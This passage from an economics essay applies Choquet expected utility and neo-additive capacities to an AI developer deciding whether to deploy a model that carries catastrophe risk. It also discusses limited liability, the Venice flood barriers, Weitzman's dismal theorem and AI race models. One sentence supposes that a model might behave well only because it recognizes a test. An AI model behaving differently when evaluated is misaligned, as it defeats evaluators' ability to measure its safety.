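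In the deployment example, suppose Ursula has linear utility and assigns catastrophe the reference probability of 0.05, while Victor has the pessimistic capacity, with v(N) = 0.68 and v(C) = 0.03. Both of his values are below hers, so with linear or concave utility he prefers safety more than she does. If his utility is instead the square of his wealth, L(q) is q², which is 0.9025 for bets on N and 0.0025 for bets on C. His v(N) is below the first threshold, but his v(C) is above the second, so he is more cautious than Ursula about deploying but less cautious about betting on a catastrophe. For example, a bet that gains 380 in a catastrophe and loses 20 otherwise leaves Ursula indifferent, while Victor values it at about +11.

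### More than two outcomes

Cohen and Meilijson prove that the two-outcome condition is enough for all options if some convex function fits between f and L. They also use a counterexample from gambling theory to argue that it isn't enough in general.

A gambler makes even-money bets, wins each with probability 0.3, and wants to reach a target of 1. Under the best strategy, the chance of success is 0.09 from a starting sum of 1/4, 0.3 from 1/2 and 0.51 from 3/4. Ursula has linear utility and ordinary probabilities. Victor uses the gambler's chance of success both as his utility for money and to transform her probabilities, so f and L coincide and he passes the two-outcome test. Cohen and Meilijson describe a three-outcome option that Ursula likes slightly less than a sure 0.7715. They report that Victor prefers the option, which gives him a utility of 0.5182, compared with 0.5154 for the sure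 amount.

The printed figure is wrong because it uses 0.62 instead of 0.38 as the utility of the middle outcome. Victor's decision weights are 0.51 on the best outcome, which has utility 1, and 0.0132 on the middle one. The worst outcome adds almost nothing. The total is 0.51 + 0.0132 × 0.38 = 0.5150, so Victor also takes the sure amount.

The abstract of the published version, *Preference for safety under the Choquet model* (Cohen and Meilijson, 2014), still reports a counterexample from casino theory, so the conclusion may be right even though these figures don't support it. Either way, anyone comparing developers over more than two outcomes should look for the convex function rather than rely on the two-outcome test.

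### Developers who gain disproportionately from winning

A developer might have convex utility because it expects the market leader to take most of the rewards, so that each extra dollar matters more than the last. Whether pessimism can still stop it from deploying depends on how convex its utility is.

The firm holds back if

v(N) × [u(130) − u(120)] ≤ (1 − v(N)) × [u(120) − u(20)]

We can divide each utility difference by the dollars involved to get the average utility of a dollar gained and of a dollar lost. The firm holds back if the ratio of the first to the second is at most 100 × (1 − v(N)) / (10 × v(N)). This limit is 0.53 when the weight on catastrophe is 0.05, and 4.7 when the weight is 0.32.

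| Utility of wealth | Utility per dollar gained ÷ per dollar lost | Value of deploying, weight 0.05 | Value of deploying, weight 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.45 | −1.6 | −48.6 |
| Linear | 1 | +4.5 | −25.2 |
| Square | 1.8 | +6.8 | −12.2 |
| Fourth power | 3.8 | +8.3 | −1.9 |
| Fifth power | 4.9 | +8.7 | +0.4 |

Pessimism stops even the extremely risk-seeking firm whose utility is the fourth power of its wealth from deploying, but the firm whose utility is the fifth power of its wealth still deploys.

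Going from a weight of 0.05 to 0.32 raises the limit by a factor of

(0.32/0.68) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 8.9

This is an odds ratio. The reference odds against safety are 1 to 19, and the pessimist treats them as about 1 to 2. *More pessimism than greediness* (Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson, 2005) builds a general theory from such ratios for people who know the probabilities but reweight them. The index of pessimism is the smallest factor by which a person inflates the odds against winning, over all probabilities of winning. For example, someone who replaces each probability p of winning by p² inflates the odds by (1 + p)/p. This factor is always more than 2 but approaches 2 as p approaches 1, so this person's index of pessimism is 2. The index of greediness is the largest ratio of the slope of utility at a higher level of wealth to the slope at a lower one. It equals 1 if utility is concave.

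They prove that a person dislikes every monotone increase in risk exactly when the person's pessimism is at least as large as their greediness. A monotone increase in risk adds a mean-zero gamble that pays more in states where the person is already better off. This makes good outcomes better and bad outcomes worse, like raising the stakes of an existing bet.

Grant and Quiggin (2005), in *Increasing uncertainty*, extend the result to CEU, where there may be no probabilities and so no mean to preserve. They use elementary bets, which add a fixed amount in the better states and take away a fixed amount in the worse ones. One decision-maker is at least as averse to uncertainty as another if she refuses every elementary bet that the other refuses, whatever position they both start from. They prove that this holds exactly when her relative pessimism is at least as large as her relative greediness,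 both measured against the other decision-maker. Their proof assumes that the capacities take every value between 0 and 1, which would require many more events than N and C, but the calculation for a single event is the same.

The benchmark is the linear firm with P(C) = 0.05. For bets on safety, the pessimist's factor is 8.9, so it refuses every elementary bet on safety that the benchmark refuses, as long as its utility is never more than 8.9 times as steep at a higher level of wealth as at a lower one. Squared wealth meets this condition between 20 and 130, where its slope rises by a factor of at most 6.5. The fourth power does not, because its slope rises by a factor of about 275 over the same range. A pessimist with that utility still refuses the deployment in the table, but this is a much weaker requirement than refusing every gamble that the benchmark refuses.

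The index must also cover bets on catastrophe. For these, the pessimist's odds against winning are 0.97/0.03 and the benchmark's are 0.95/0.05, so they differ by a factor of only 1.7. Since the index is the smallest factor over all events, 1.7 is the most greediness that the pessimist's capacity can offset overall. The firm with squared wealth exceeds this limit, which is why it accepted the bet that gains 380 in a catastrophe. A regulator who cares only about deployment can reasonably use the larger factor for bets on safety, because deployment is a bet on safety.

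Pessimism does not help at all against some other risks. Chateauneuf and colleagues point out that a person who dislikes every mean-preserving spread, including those that affect only the good outcomes, must have concave utility, however pessimistic they are. Suppose that after a safe deployment a fair coin decides whether the firm earns 20 or nothing, instead of a sure 10. In Schmeidler's version of CEU, the coin splits the weight of 0.68 evenly between the two outcomes. The pessimist with squared wealth would then value deployment at −11.9 rather than −12.2. It still would not deploy, because of the possible catastrophe, but it prefers the coin flip to the sure 10.

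### Limited liability

So far, we have assumed that the firm bears the whole loss of 100. Suppose instead that a catastrophe does far more damage than the firm could pay for. The firm is worth 120, so it can lose at most 120. With linear utility, its break-even weight on catastrophe is 10/130, or about 0.077, however large the harm to other people.

Someone who counted all the harm would need much stronger evidence of safety. Their break-even weight would be 10/1,010, or about 0.01, if the total harm were 1,000, and about 0.001 if it were 10,000. At an agreed probability of 0.05, the firm values deployment at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 120 = +3.5 and goes ahead, while someone who counts a total harm of 1,000 values it at −40.5.

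A more pessimistic capacity does not fix this. It may raise the firm's weight on catastrophe above 0.077, and the firm will then hold back, but it would hold back at the same weight if nobody else were in danger. The capacity changes only the weight on the firm's loss, and the loss stays at 120. Harm beyond that can affect the decision only if it enters the payoffs, for instance because the firm's owners care about other people. Suing the firm for more than 120 would not help, because it could not pay the excess.

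Economists have long suspected that such limits encourage risk-taking. Adam Smith thought that the "total exemption from trouble and from risk, beyond a limited sum" led people to invest in joint stock companies when they would never have risked their fortunes in a private partnership. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, turn this into a theorem about expected utility. They treat bankruptcy, or a manager's freedom to leave, as an outside option that someone can take after seeing a gamble's outcome. Access to an outside option always makes a person's choices less risk averse, and no other kind of change to a decision problem always has this effect.

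The same reasoning also applies under CEU. A fallback raises the payoff in the worst outcomes and never lowers it elsewhere, so by monotonicity it cannot reduce the Choquet value of deploying. It leaves the value of holding back unchanged as long as holding back is better than the fallback. For example, a firm with logarithmic utility that might lose all 120 would refuse to deploy at any positive weight on catastrophe, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If its founders could always keep 20, the firm would deploy at any weight below 0.043.

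Curello and colleagues also prove a converse, that any reduction in risk aversion could have come from an outside option. A person's choices therefore give only a lower bound on their true risk aversion. A developer that takes large risks may have little aversion to risk, or it may just have a good outside option.

### What the developer would have to choose

Pessimism is also hard to infer from choices. Part of a 0.32 weight on catastrophe may come from overweighting bad outcomes even when the odds are known, and better evaluations would not remove that part.

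*Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, by Zachary Van Oosten and Ruodu Wang, gives an example in which ambiguity aversion and ordinary risk aversion lead to identical choices. One person has linear utility and a best-guess probability that she worries is wrong. For every alternative probability, she calculates the expected payoff and adds a penalty that grows with the alternative's distance from her guess, then takes the lowest total. Another person fully trusts the same best guess and has exponential utility, −exp(−x/β), where β also sets the size of the first person's penalty. With P(C) = 0.05 and β = 50, both value deployment at −6.9, the first because of ambiguity and the second because of risk aversion.

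Van Oosten and Wang separate the two attitudes by assuming that the decision-maker also faces events with known odds, such as spins of a fair roulette wheel. In their model, the weight on the better of two outcomes is g(ν(N)). The capacity ν reflects the evidence and the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity, the distortion g reflects how the decision-maker treats known probabilities, and utility u works as before. They prove that choices determine ν and g uniquely, and u up to the choice of zero and unit.

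A developer could reveal all three through the following choices. It would make them while holding back, so that it had no other stake in a catastrophe.

1. **Bets on the model against bets on the wheel.** Offer the firm a prize if N happens, and find the known chance of the same prize that it likes equally well. This is the matching probability of N, and it equals ν(N). Utility and distortion drop out, because both bets have the same prize and the firm distorts equal chances equally. Then do the same for C.
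2. **Coin flips for different amounts.** Pick a high amount x, a low amount y and something in between, z. Find the sure amount that the firm likes as much as a coin flip for x or z, and the sure amount that it likes as much as a flip for z or y. Adjust z until the firm is indifferent between a flip for x or y and a flip for those two sure amounts. The utility of z is then exactly halfway between the utilities of x and y, whatever weight the firm gives to heads. Between a wealth of 20 and a wealth of 130, the halfway point is 75 for a linear firm and 51 for a logarithmic one.
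3. **Sure amounts against known chances.** Offer a wealth of 130 with a known chance of 0.95 and 20 otherwise, and find the sure amount that the firm likes equally well. Since its utility is now known, this amount reveals g(0.95). Other chances reveal the rest of g.

These choices would distinguish three linear firms that all put a weight of 0.32 on catastrophe. The first doesn't distort known probabilities. The second distorts them with the function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains. The third perceives no ambiguity and distorts a known probability of 0.95 to 0.68.

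| Distortion of known chances | Matching probability of N | Weight on C now | Weight on C if P(C) were known to be 0.05 | Value of deploying in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.05 | +4.5 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −12.7 |
| Reduces 0.95 to 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.32 | −25.2 |

All three firms hold back today, but only the firm without distortion would deploy if evaluators established that the probability of catastrophe is 0.05.

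Matching probabilities can also be used to compare laboratories that differ in everything else. Van Oosten and Wang call decision-maker A more ambiguity averse than B if, whenever B would rather bet on an event with known odds than on some given event, A would too. They prove that this holds exactly when A's matching probability is no higher than B's for every event, even if A and B have different utility functions and distortions. A comparison that covers all options, not just bets for a fixed prize, again requires utility and distortion to be identical.

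A matching probability can still mix belief with attitude. If the firm's matching probabilities are 0.68 for N and 0.32 for C, which add up to one, the firm may simply believe that catastrophe has a probability of 0.32. If they are 0.68 and 0.03, the missing 0.29 is a sign of ambiguity aversion, but the firm's best guess of the probability of catastrophe is still unknown. *A unified treatment of risk and ambiguity within a rank-dependent framework* (Buchak, 2025) treats probability assessments and attitudes to ambiguity as separate features of preference, alongside utility and the attitude to known risks.

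The bet on C would be the hardest of these choices to set up. A prize that arrives only after a catastrophe is worth little if the payer might be bankrupt or the firm might no longer exist. A firm that turned down the bet for those reasons would seem to have a very low v(C), whatever it thought of the evidence. Bets on N have a milder version of the same problem, since the alternative roulette bet might have to pay out after a catastrophe. An evaluator could reduce the problem by using less drastic events, such as whether a model will fail a particular security test next month, but would then have to assume that the firm treats ambiguity about catastrophe in the same way.

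## The extra weight on the worst and best outcomes

Even if the payment problems could be solved, an evaluator would have to offer a great many bets, because a general capacity needs a separate value for almost every event. With ten possible states of the world, that means 1,022 values. In *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, Chateauneuf, Grant and Eichberger (2003, published in a journal in 2007) proposed "neo-additive" (short for "non-extreme-outcome-additive") capacities, which need only an ordinary probability and two further numbers.

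### Two numbers and a probability

Take the reference probability P and two numbers, γ for pessimism and λ for optimism, which are not negative and add up to at most 1. For every event A other than the impossible one and the certain one,

v(A) = λ + (1 − γ − λ) × P(A)

This is a weighted average of three simpler capacities. The first, with weight γ, is the capacity for total ignorance, whose Choquet integral is the worst utility. The second, with weight λ, is the extreme optimist's version, whose integral is the best utility. The third is P itself, and its integral is expected utility. Averaging capacities also averages their Choquet integrals, because each layer of the integral is multiplied by a capacity. Therefore

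CEU = γ × worst utility + λ × best utility + (1 − γ − λ) × expected utility

Several older rules are special cases. If γ and λ are both 0, the rule is expected utility. If γ is 1, only the worst outcome counts. If γ and λ add up to 1, probabilities no longer matter and the rule becomes Hurwicz's mix of the best and worst outcomes. Itzhak Gilboa and Jean-Yves Jaffray separately axiomatized rules that combine expected utility with the worst outcome in 1988, and Michèle Cohen added the best outcome in 1992, but all three assumed known probabilities. Chateauneuf and colleagues derived the rule without that assumption.

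The sum γ + λ can be read as the degree of ambiguity, and γ/(γ + λ) as the degree of pessimism. Yager's rule gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. The ignorance of 0.29 corresponds to γ + λ. Dividing 0.03 by the remaining mass of 0.71 gives a catastrophe probability of 0.042, the same as under Dempster's rule.

### A weight that better test results cannot remove

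Let p be the probability of catastrophe. The firm's decision weight on catastrophe is 1 − v(N), which works out as

γ + (1 − γ − λ) × p

With γ = λ = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the weight is 0.14, well above the linear firm's break-even of 0.091. Now suppose better safeguards cut p to 0.005.

| Probability of catastrophe | Weight under expected utility | Value of deploying | Weight with γ = λ = 0.1 | Value of deploying |
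|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | +4.5 | 0.14 | −5.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | +9.5 | 0.104 | −1.4 |
| 0, but still possible | 0 | +10 | 0.10 | −1 |
| Impossible | 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 |

The weight on catastrophe is at least γ unless the firm considers catastrophe impossible. The third row is correct because an event can have zero probability and still be possible. A dart thrown at a board, for example, has zero probability of hitting any exact point, yet it hits one. A neo-additive capacity gives such an event the full weight γ if it brings the worst outcome. So no evidence about p could convince this firm that deployment is justified.

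This is arguably prudent. Chateauneuf and colleagues show that the rule is equivalent to considering a range of probabilities and taking a weighted average of the worst and best expected utilities over that range. At p = 0.05, the range for catastrophe runs from 0.04 to 0.24, and the firm uses the midpoint. At p = 0.005, the range runs from 0.004 to 0.204, which is lower but just as wide. The unchanged width makes sense if the firm worries that its tests measure the wrong thing. A model might behave well only because it recognizes a test, and then a better score on the same test is no reason to narrow the range.

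But evidence about the tests themselves should narrow the range. The formula allows for this, since the firm can lower γ and λ when it becomes more confident in P, although how it should update them after a given result is disputed. A firm that keeps γ at 0.1 whatever it learns would refuse to deploy this model regardless, so it has no reason to make the model safer.

The firm's decision also depends heavily on the exact value of γ. If γ were 0.09 instead of 0.10, the firm would deploy once p fell below about 0.0011. If γ stayed at 0.10 but deployment earned 12 instead of 10, the break-even weight would be 0.107, and the firm would deploy at p = 0.005. Probably no one could measure γ accurately enough to justify never deploying over deploying when p is about one in a thousand.

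The extra weight γ goes to whichever outcome is worst, however unlikely it is. Suppose someone points out a one-in-a-billion chance that deployment costs the firm its entire 120. At p = 0.05, the value of deploying falls from −5.4 to −7.4, because all of γ moves to the new outcome, leaving the loss of 100 with a weight of only 0.04. A firm that uses this rule will argue about which remote scenarios count as possible, and hardly at all about how likely they are.

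Much of the trouble comes from a simplification by Chateauneuf and colleagues, who wanted a straight-line version of the curves that experimenters had estimated for known probabilities. Prelec writes in *The Probability Weighting Function* that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and that the curve crosses the diagonal at about 1/3. A neo-additive line crosses there if γ is twice λ, but it jumps at zero, while Prelec's curve falls smoothly to zero. With the exponent of 0.74 used earlier, his curve gives a 0.05 chance of catastrophe a weight of 0.105 and a 0.005 chance a weight of 0.032. A linear firm with those weights refuses in the first case and deploys in the second. A firm can therefore overweight rare catastrophes and still respond to evidence, so the permanent refusal looks to me like a defect of the straight line.

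### The same weight for windfalls

Optimism has the same insensitivity. Add a one-in-a-million chance that deployment earns 1,000, and keep γ = λ = 0.1 and p = 0.05. The value of deploying becomes

0.1 × (−100) + 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 4.5 = +93.6

The firm that no safety evidence could persuade now deploys, and it would still deploy if p were 0.9. Chateauneuf and colleagues consider this sort of behaviour a strength of the model, because the model can then explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. They show that a person with any positive λ will buy some unfair ticket with a large enough prize, however concave their utility. They also argue that a little optimism keeps a start-up's share price up even as its chance of success approaches zero. Their 2003 proof of that claim works only for investors with linear utility, because one of its inequalities is in the wrong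 direction for risk-averse investors.

A modeller can choose other combinations of attitudes. *Precautionary principle as a rule of choice with optimism on windfall gains* (Basili, Chateauneuf and Fontini, 2008) proposes a characterization of the precautionary principle in which the decision-maker is neutral about familiar outcomes. Among unfamiliar outcomes, the decision-maker is pessimistic about catastrophic losses and optimistic about windfall gains.

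An earlier model by the same three economists reverses these attitudes. In *Choices Under Ambiguity With Familiar And Unfamiliar Outcomes* (Basili, Chateauneuf and Fontini, 2005; first circulated in 2004), the decision-maker is pessimistic about unfamiliar gains and optimistic about unfamiliar losses, and so underestimates both.

Suppose that catastrophe is unfamiliar and has a reference probability of 0.05. With linear utility, deploying is worth −1 if the 2008 decision-maker doubles that probability to a weight of 0.10, and +7.25 if the earlier one halves it to 0.025. Both models use a Choquet integral, which doesn't favour either weighting, so the caution in the 2008 model comes from its assumptions.

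This flexibility is useful for describing people. Ericson and Kruse (2013), in *Preference Representations for Catastrophic Risk Analysis*, want a model that can cover everything from ignoring catastrophic risks to seriously exaggerating them. The flexibility is much less useful to a developer looking for advice. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* studies irreversible decisions made over two periods and finds that the precautionary principle applies more often when the decision-maker's optimism is intermediate, so more pessimism does not always mean more precaution.

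### Venice's flood barriers

Fontini, Umgiesser and Vergano (2008), in *The Role of Ambiguity in the Evaluation of the Net Benefits*, applied the neo-additive rule to the mobile barriers that close off the Venice lagoon at high tide. They estimated yearly net benefits for 12 scenarios, which combine three possible rises in sea level and two tide heights at which to close the barriers, with or without a 10 cm margin for forecasting errors. The benefits are avoided repairs and care costs, and tourist spending that floods would have prevented. The costs are running the barriers and delaying ships. They left out construction, then estimated at about €4.3 billion.

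| Closing height and margin | No rise | 30 cm rise | 50 cm rise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm, no margin | 120.7 | 234.6 | 327.8 | 227.7 |
| 100 cm, 10 cm margin | 178.2 | 232.7 | 373.3 | 261.4 |
| 110 cm, no margin | −6.5 | 198.7 | 270.3 | 154.2 |
| 110 cm, 10 cm margin | 120.7 | 198.2 | 329.5 | 216.1 |

The amounts are in millions of euros a year. The one negative figure comes from a forecasting error that lets a 144 cm tide into the city.

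Nobody had probabilities for the scenarios, so Fontini and colleagues weighted all 12 equally and got an average of 214.8. For the pessimist they used 178.2, the highest of the four policies' worst results, and for the optimist 373.3, the highest result of all. An even mix of the two gives 275.7. The mix equals the 214.8 average when it puts a weight of 0.81 on the pessimistic figure and 0.19 on the optimistic one. They conclude that the officials who financed the barriers had implicitly been pessimistic.

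That conclusion is shaky. The 0.81 reflects where the average falls between two extremes, so anybody who used the average would get the same label. It also mixes policies, because the average covers all four while both extremes belong to the second row. With the second row's own average of 261.4, the implied pessimism is 0.57. With the lowest of all 12 results, −6.5, as the worst case, it is 0.42, and the same officials would be classed as mild optimists.

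The attitude would not have changed what Venice should do with the barriers either. The second row has the best worst case, the best average and the best best case, so with equal weights on the three sea levels, it ranks first for every choice of γ and λ.

If flood barriers are judged by their net benefit, the worst case is the one in which the sea does not rise, because the barriers then prevent less damage. Pessimism therefore lowers the value of flood protection. Someone who compared the whole city's position with and without barriers would probably put the extra weight on high seas, where the flooding is worst, and value the barriers more. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a safety measure. If it applied its pessimism to the measure's net benefit, it would give extra weight to the case in which there was no danger to guard against.

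High seas may not be the best case even for the barriers. *Boon and burden*, a later cost-benefit study, finds that the barriers' economic benefits largely outweigh construction costs and lost port revenue. It also finds that increasingly frequent closures threaten the system's viability and the lagoon's ecosystem.

### Losses without a floor

None of the Venice scenarios is a catastrophe in the sense of this example. The neo-additive formula breaks down when utility has no lower bound. Suppose an option loses 2 units of utility with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/16, 8 with probability 1/64, and so on without end. The expected loss is only 1, but the worst utility is minus infinity, so any positive γ makes the option's value minus infinity. A safer option with half the probability of each loss would also be worth minus infinity, so the formula would rank the two equally. If gains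 were unbounded as well, the value would be undefined.

The firm itself escapes this with linear utility because it can lose at most 120. For society there is no such obvious cap.

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, worries about the opposite failure, that expected utility neglects rare disasters. At p = 0.05 the linear firm prefers deploying by 4.5. A newly discovered event that turned a gain of 10 into a loss of 120 would lower the payoff by 130, so it could reverse the decision only if its probability were above about 0.035. Chichilnisky proves more generally, assuming bounded utility, that whenever one option has strictly higher expected utility, there is some probability below which no event can change the ranking, whatever happens in it.

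She calls this insensitivity to small-probability events and rules it out with an axiom. A second axiom rules out insensitivity to large-probability events, and a third requires the criterion to be linear and continuous in utilities. Every criterion that satisfies all three is a mix of expected utility and an extra term. If the states form an endless list with shrinking probabilities, the extra term depends only on the utilities arbitrarily far down the list, so changing the utilities of the first million states has no effect on it.

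The word "insensitivity" overstates the problem, because the threshold depends on the two options, and any event with positive probability would reverse some choices. Her extra term is also not specific to catastrophes, since it would make an option more attractive if the remotest states on the list were windfalls. With only N and C, the list is finite, so no criterion can satisfy the axioms. The criterion is also linear, so it obeys independence and cannot produce Ellsberg's choices.

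Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derives extreme caution from expected utility alone. In his argument, the dismal theorem, society must estimate the spread of future outcomes from limited data. Even if outcomes follow a normal distribution once the spread is known, averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with much fatter tails. With a standard concave utility function (relative risk aversion of 2), an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much at 1% of today's consumption, and a million times as much at 0.1%. As disasters get worse, this value grows faster than their probability shrinks. The expected value of a sure extra unit in the future is therefore infinite, and society should give up almost anything today to secure it.

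Weitzman keeps the answer finite by putting a floor under consumption, which he ties to the value people place on avoiding death. Valuing a life at 100 years' consumption puts the floor at about 1% of today's level, and valuing it at 1,000 years' puts it at about 0.1%. He proves that the answer grows without limit as that value does. With a fixed floor, more data eventually brings the answer close to the true one, whereas more evidence does not do this for the firm with γ = 0.1. But for any given amount of data, a low enough floor will dominate the result.

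He suggests that this may make a separate postulate of ambiguity aversion unnecessary, at least for open-ended catastrophes. It would not replace the postulate elsewhere, because people prefer the known urn even when the most they can miss out on is $100, and fat tails don't explain that preference.

William Nordhaus, the best-known critic, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on risk aversion. Nordhaus (2010) examines how far those conditions extend. Changing the utility function slightly, for instance by adding a small constant to consumption, removes the infinity. Weitzman had expected this move, and argued that it replaces infinity with a very large number that depends on a constant nobody knows how to choose. In Weitzman (2011), he said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

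Bounded utility is still the obvious reply to unbounded losses, but Ericson and Kruse describe a dilemma. Without a bound, an arbitrarily bad outcome with a vanishing probability determines every choice, which they call the "tyranny of catastrophic risks". With a bound, any catastrophe that is improbable enough has a negligible effect on expected utility.

A neo-additive firm with bounded utility assigns finite values and never ignores a possible catastrophe. But if it puts an extra weight of γ = 0.1 on the worst outcome and the gain is 10, any possible loss above 90 rules out deployment, however improbable it is. If the worst loss to society were 10,000, expected utility would allow deployment once the probability fell below about 0.001. The neo-additive rule would also require γ to be below about 0.001, and no test of the AI model can show that γ is that small.

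## When holding back is also dangerous

In the running example, the firm earns 0 for certain if it holds back. That is unrealistic if a rival might deploy a similar model, because the catastrophe could then happen even if the firm holds back. In that case, putting extra weight on the worst outcome may no longer favour holding back.

### A worst case that both options share

Suppose a catastrophe has a utility of −20 for a developer, whoever causes it. Deploying safely has a utility of 1, and holding back without a catastrophe has a utility of 0. The chance of catastrophe is 0.05 if the developer holds back and 0.10 if it deploys. Expected utility favours restraint:

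- hold back: 0.05 × (−20) + 0.95 × 0 = −1.0
- deploy: 0.10 × (−20) + 0.90 × 1 = −1.1

The developer now has a neo-additive capacity, which puts an extra weight of γ = 0.2 on the worst outcome, an extra λ = 0.1 on the best, and the remaining 0.7 on expected utility.

| | Worst utility (weight 0.2) | Best utility (weight 0.1) | Expected utility (weight 0.7) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −20 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.70 |
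| Deploy | −20 | 1 | −1.1 | −4.67 |

The developer deploys, even though it gives the worst outcome twice as much extra weight as the best. Its pessimism lowers both totals by 4, which doesn't affect the comparison. Its optimism adds 0.1 to deployment's total, more than the 0.07 that deployment loses on expected utility.

In general, the value of deploying minus the value of holding back is

γ × (difference in worst utility) + λ × (difference in best utility) + (1 − γ − λ) × (difference in expected utility)

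If the worst utilities are equal, the first term is zero, and the developer in this example deploys if λ is above (1 − γ)/11, or about 0.073 when γ is 0.2. A higher γ lowers this threshold because it puts more weight on a shared catastrophe and less on expected utility, the only term that depends on how much danger the developer itself adds. With λ = 0.05, the developer holds back if γ is 0.2 but deploys if γ is 0.5.

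The result is fragile. If the developer assigned a slightly lower utility, −20.2, to a catastrophe it caused, deploying would be worth −4.72 and the developer would hold back. It would also hold back if restraint made catastrophe impossible, because pessimism would then count only against deployment. If λ is 0, the ranking is the same as under expected utility for any γ below 1.

With other capacities, though, even a developer with no optimism can prefer to deploy. Catastrophe may happen either way, only if the developer deploys, or not at all, and in the example these possibilities have probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Suppose the developer's evidence supports "not at all" with a mass of 0.60 and "only if it deploys" with 0.02, and leaves 0.38 as ignorance. A pessimist who uses belief as the capacity counts the ignorance as catastrophe under both options. Holding back is worth −0.38 ×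 20 = −7.6, and deploying is worth 0.60 − 0.40 × 20 = −7.4. This developer deploys because it has little evidence that holding back would help.

### The cancellation effect

A shared catastrophe can also drop out of the decision without any ambiguity. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, models two risk-neutral states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

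- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The leader and the follower face the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. If S is below one half, leading is better once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π]. But the leader's payoff is positive only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it.

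For example, if S = 0, π = 0.9, I = 5 and D = 100, the thresholds are 5.6 and 16.7. At V = 10 the leader expects −6 and the follower −10, so each player would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Increasing D to 1,000 raises the second threshold to 116.7 but leaves the first at 5.6. Tan concludes that a bigger potential catastrophe does not deter the race, and that a smaller disaster serving as a warning would not deter it either, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

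This depends heavily on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will certainly deploy something equally dangerous. Suppose the other player deploys only half the time. Waiting then carries a 0.05 chance of catastrophe, while deploying carries the same 0.10 chance as in the example above. At V = 10 and D = 100, waiting is worth −5 and deploying is still worth −6, so a risk-neutral player waits. A larger D now makes waiting more attractive than deploying by a wider margin.

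In the neo-additive example, pessimism cancels under a much weaker condition, which is that restraint leaves some possibility of the same catastrophe, even one chance in a million. An expected-utility maximizer would see a large advantage in reducing the chance from 0.10 to one in a million. The neo-additive developer would give that advantage only 70% of the weight, and its pessimism would add nothing.

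Tan's race gets worse when a player believes its rival is more careless than it is. If a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.9 and the rival's with probability 0.8, going first gains it an additional 0.1 × D, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D = 100 this premium is 10, more than the cost of deploying, so the player would deploy a system worth nothing to keep the rival from going first. A neo-additive developer would also count only part of this premium, so pessimism about a shared worst case weakens the argument for deploying first to stop a careless rival as well as the argument for restraint.

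### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan's main remedy is a liability that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system. Because the follower doesn't pay it, it does not cancel out when the leader compares deploying with holding back. Tan compares the race with a social planner who adds both players' payoffs and therefore counts D twice. With the numbers above, the planner would deploy only if V exceeded (5 + 2 × 0.1 × 100)/0.9, or 27.8. A liability of 2D, here 200, raises the leader's threshold to the same level.

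Tan describes this as eliminating the suicide region, but players may still deploy at an expected loss. At V = 30 with the liability in place, the leader expects −8 and the follower −10, so each prefers to lead. The liability does prevent deployments that the planner would reject, but the planner would accept deployment at V = 30 because the players' combined payoff is +2 if the liability payment isn't counted as a social cost.

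Tan's formula also doesn't match the proposed way of collecting the money. Under the formula, the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe. But Tan proposes that developers post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. A certain forfeit can be much smaller. In the example, a certain loss of 20 would deter as much as a 10% chance of paying 200. This matters because Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. Collateral also avoids having to collect from a bankrupt developer, or from anyone after an existential catastrophe.

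The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower gets 40% of V, the leader's threshold in the example again rises to 27.8. If the follower gets half, neither player ever gains by going first.

For the neo-additive developer, a liability restores the influence of pessimism because it makes the worst case of deploying worse than the worst case of holding back. In the first example, any liability that lowers the developer's utility after its own catastrophe by more than about 0.11 units reverses the decision. The threshold is low because the two options were nearly tied.

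### Models in which restraint lowers the risk

Several models from 2026 give a developer more influence over the danger than Tan's model does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The leader can therefore reduce the risk for both by slowing down.

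This gives almost the opposite of Tan's conclusion. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend on the current state of the race. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria. When the hazard is high, keeping pace with safety is still an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not.

In the intermediate region, what a firm should do depends on what it expects from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader's rival will race regardless. The leader's payoff per unit of current profit is 0.3396 if it keeps pace with safety until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. The same leader does better by pacing if the rival will also pace once it catches up. Mutual pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build up a lead before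 its rival notices.

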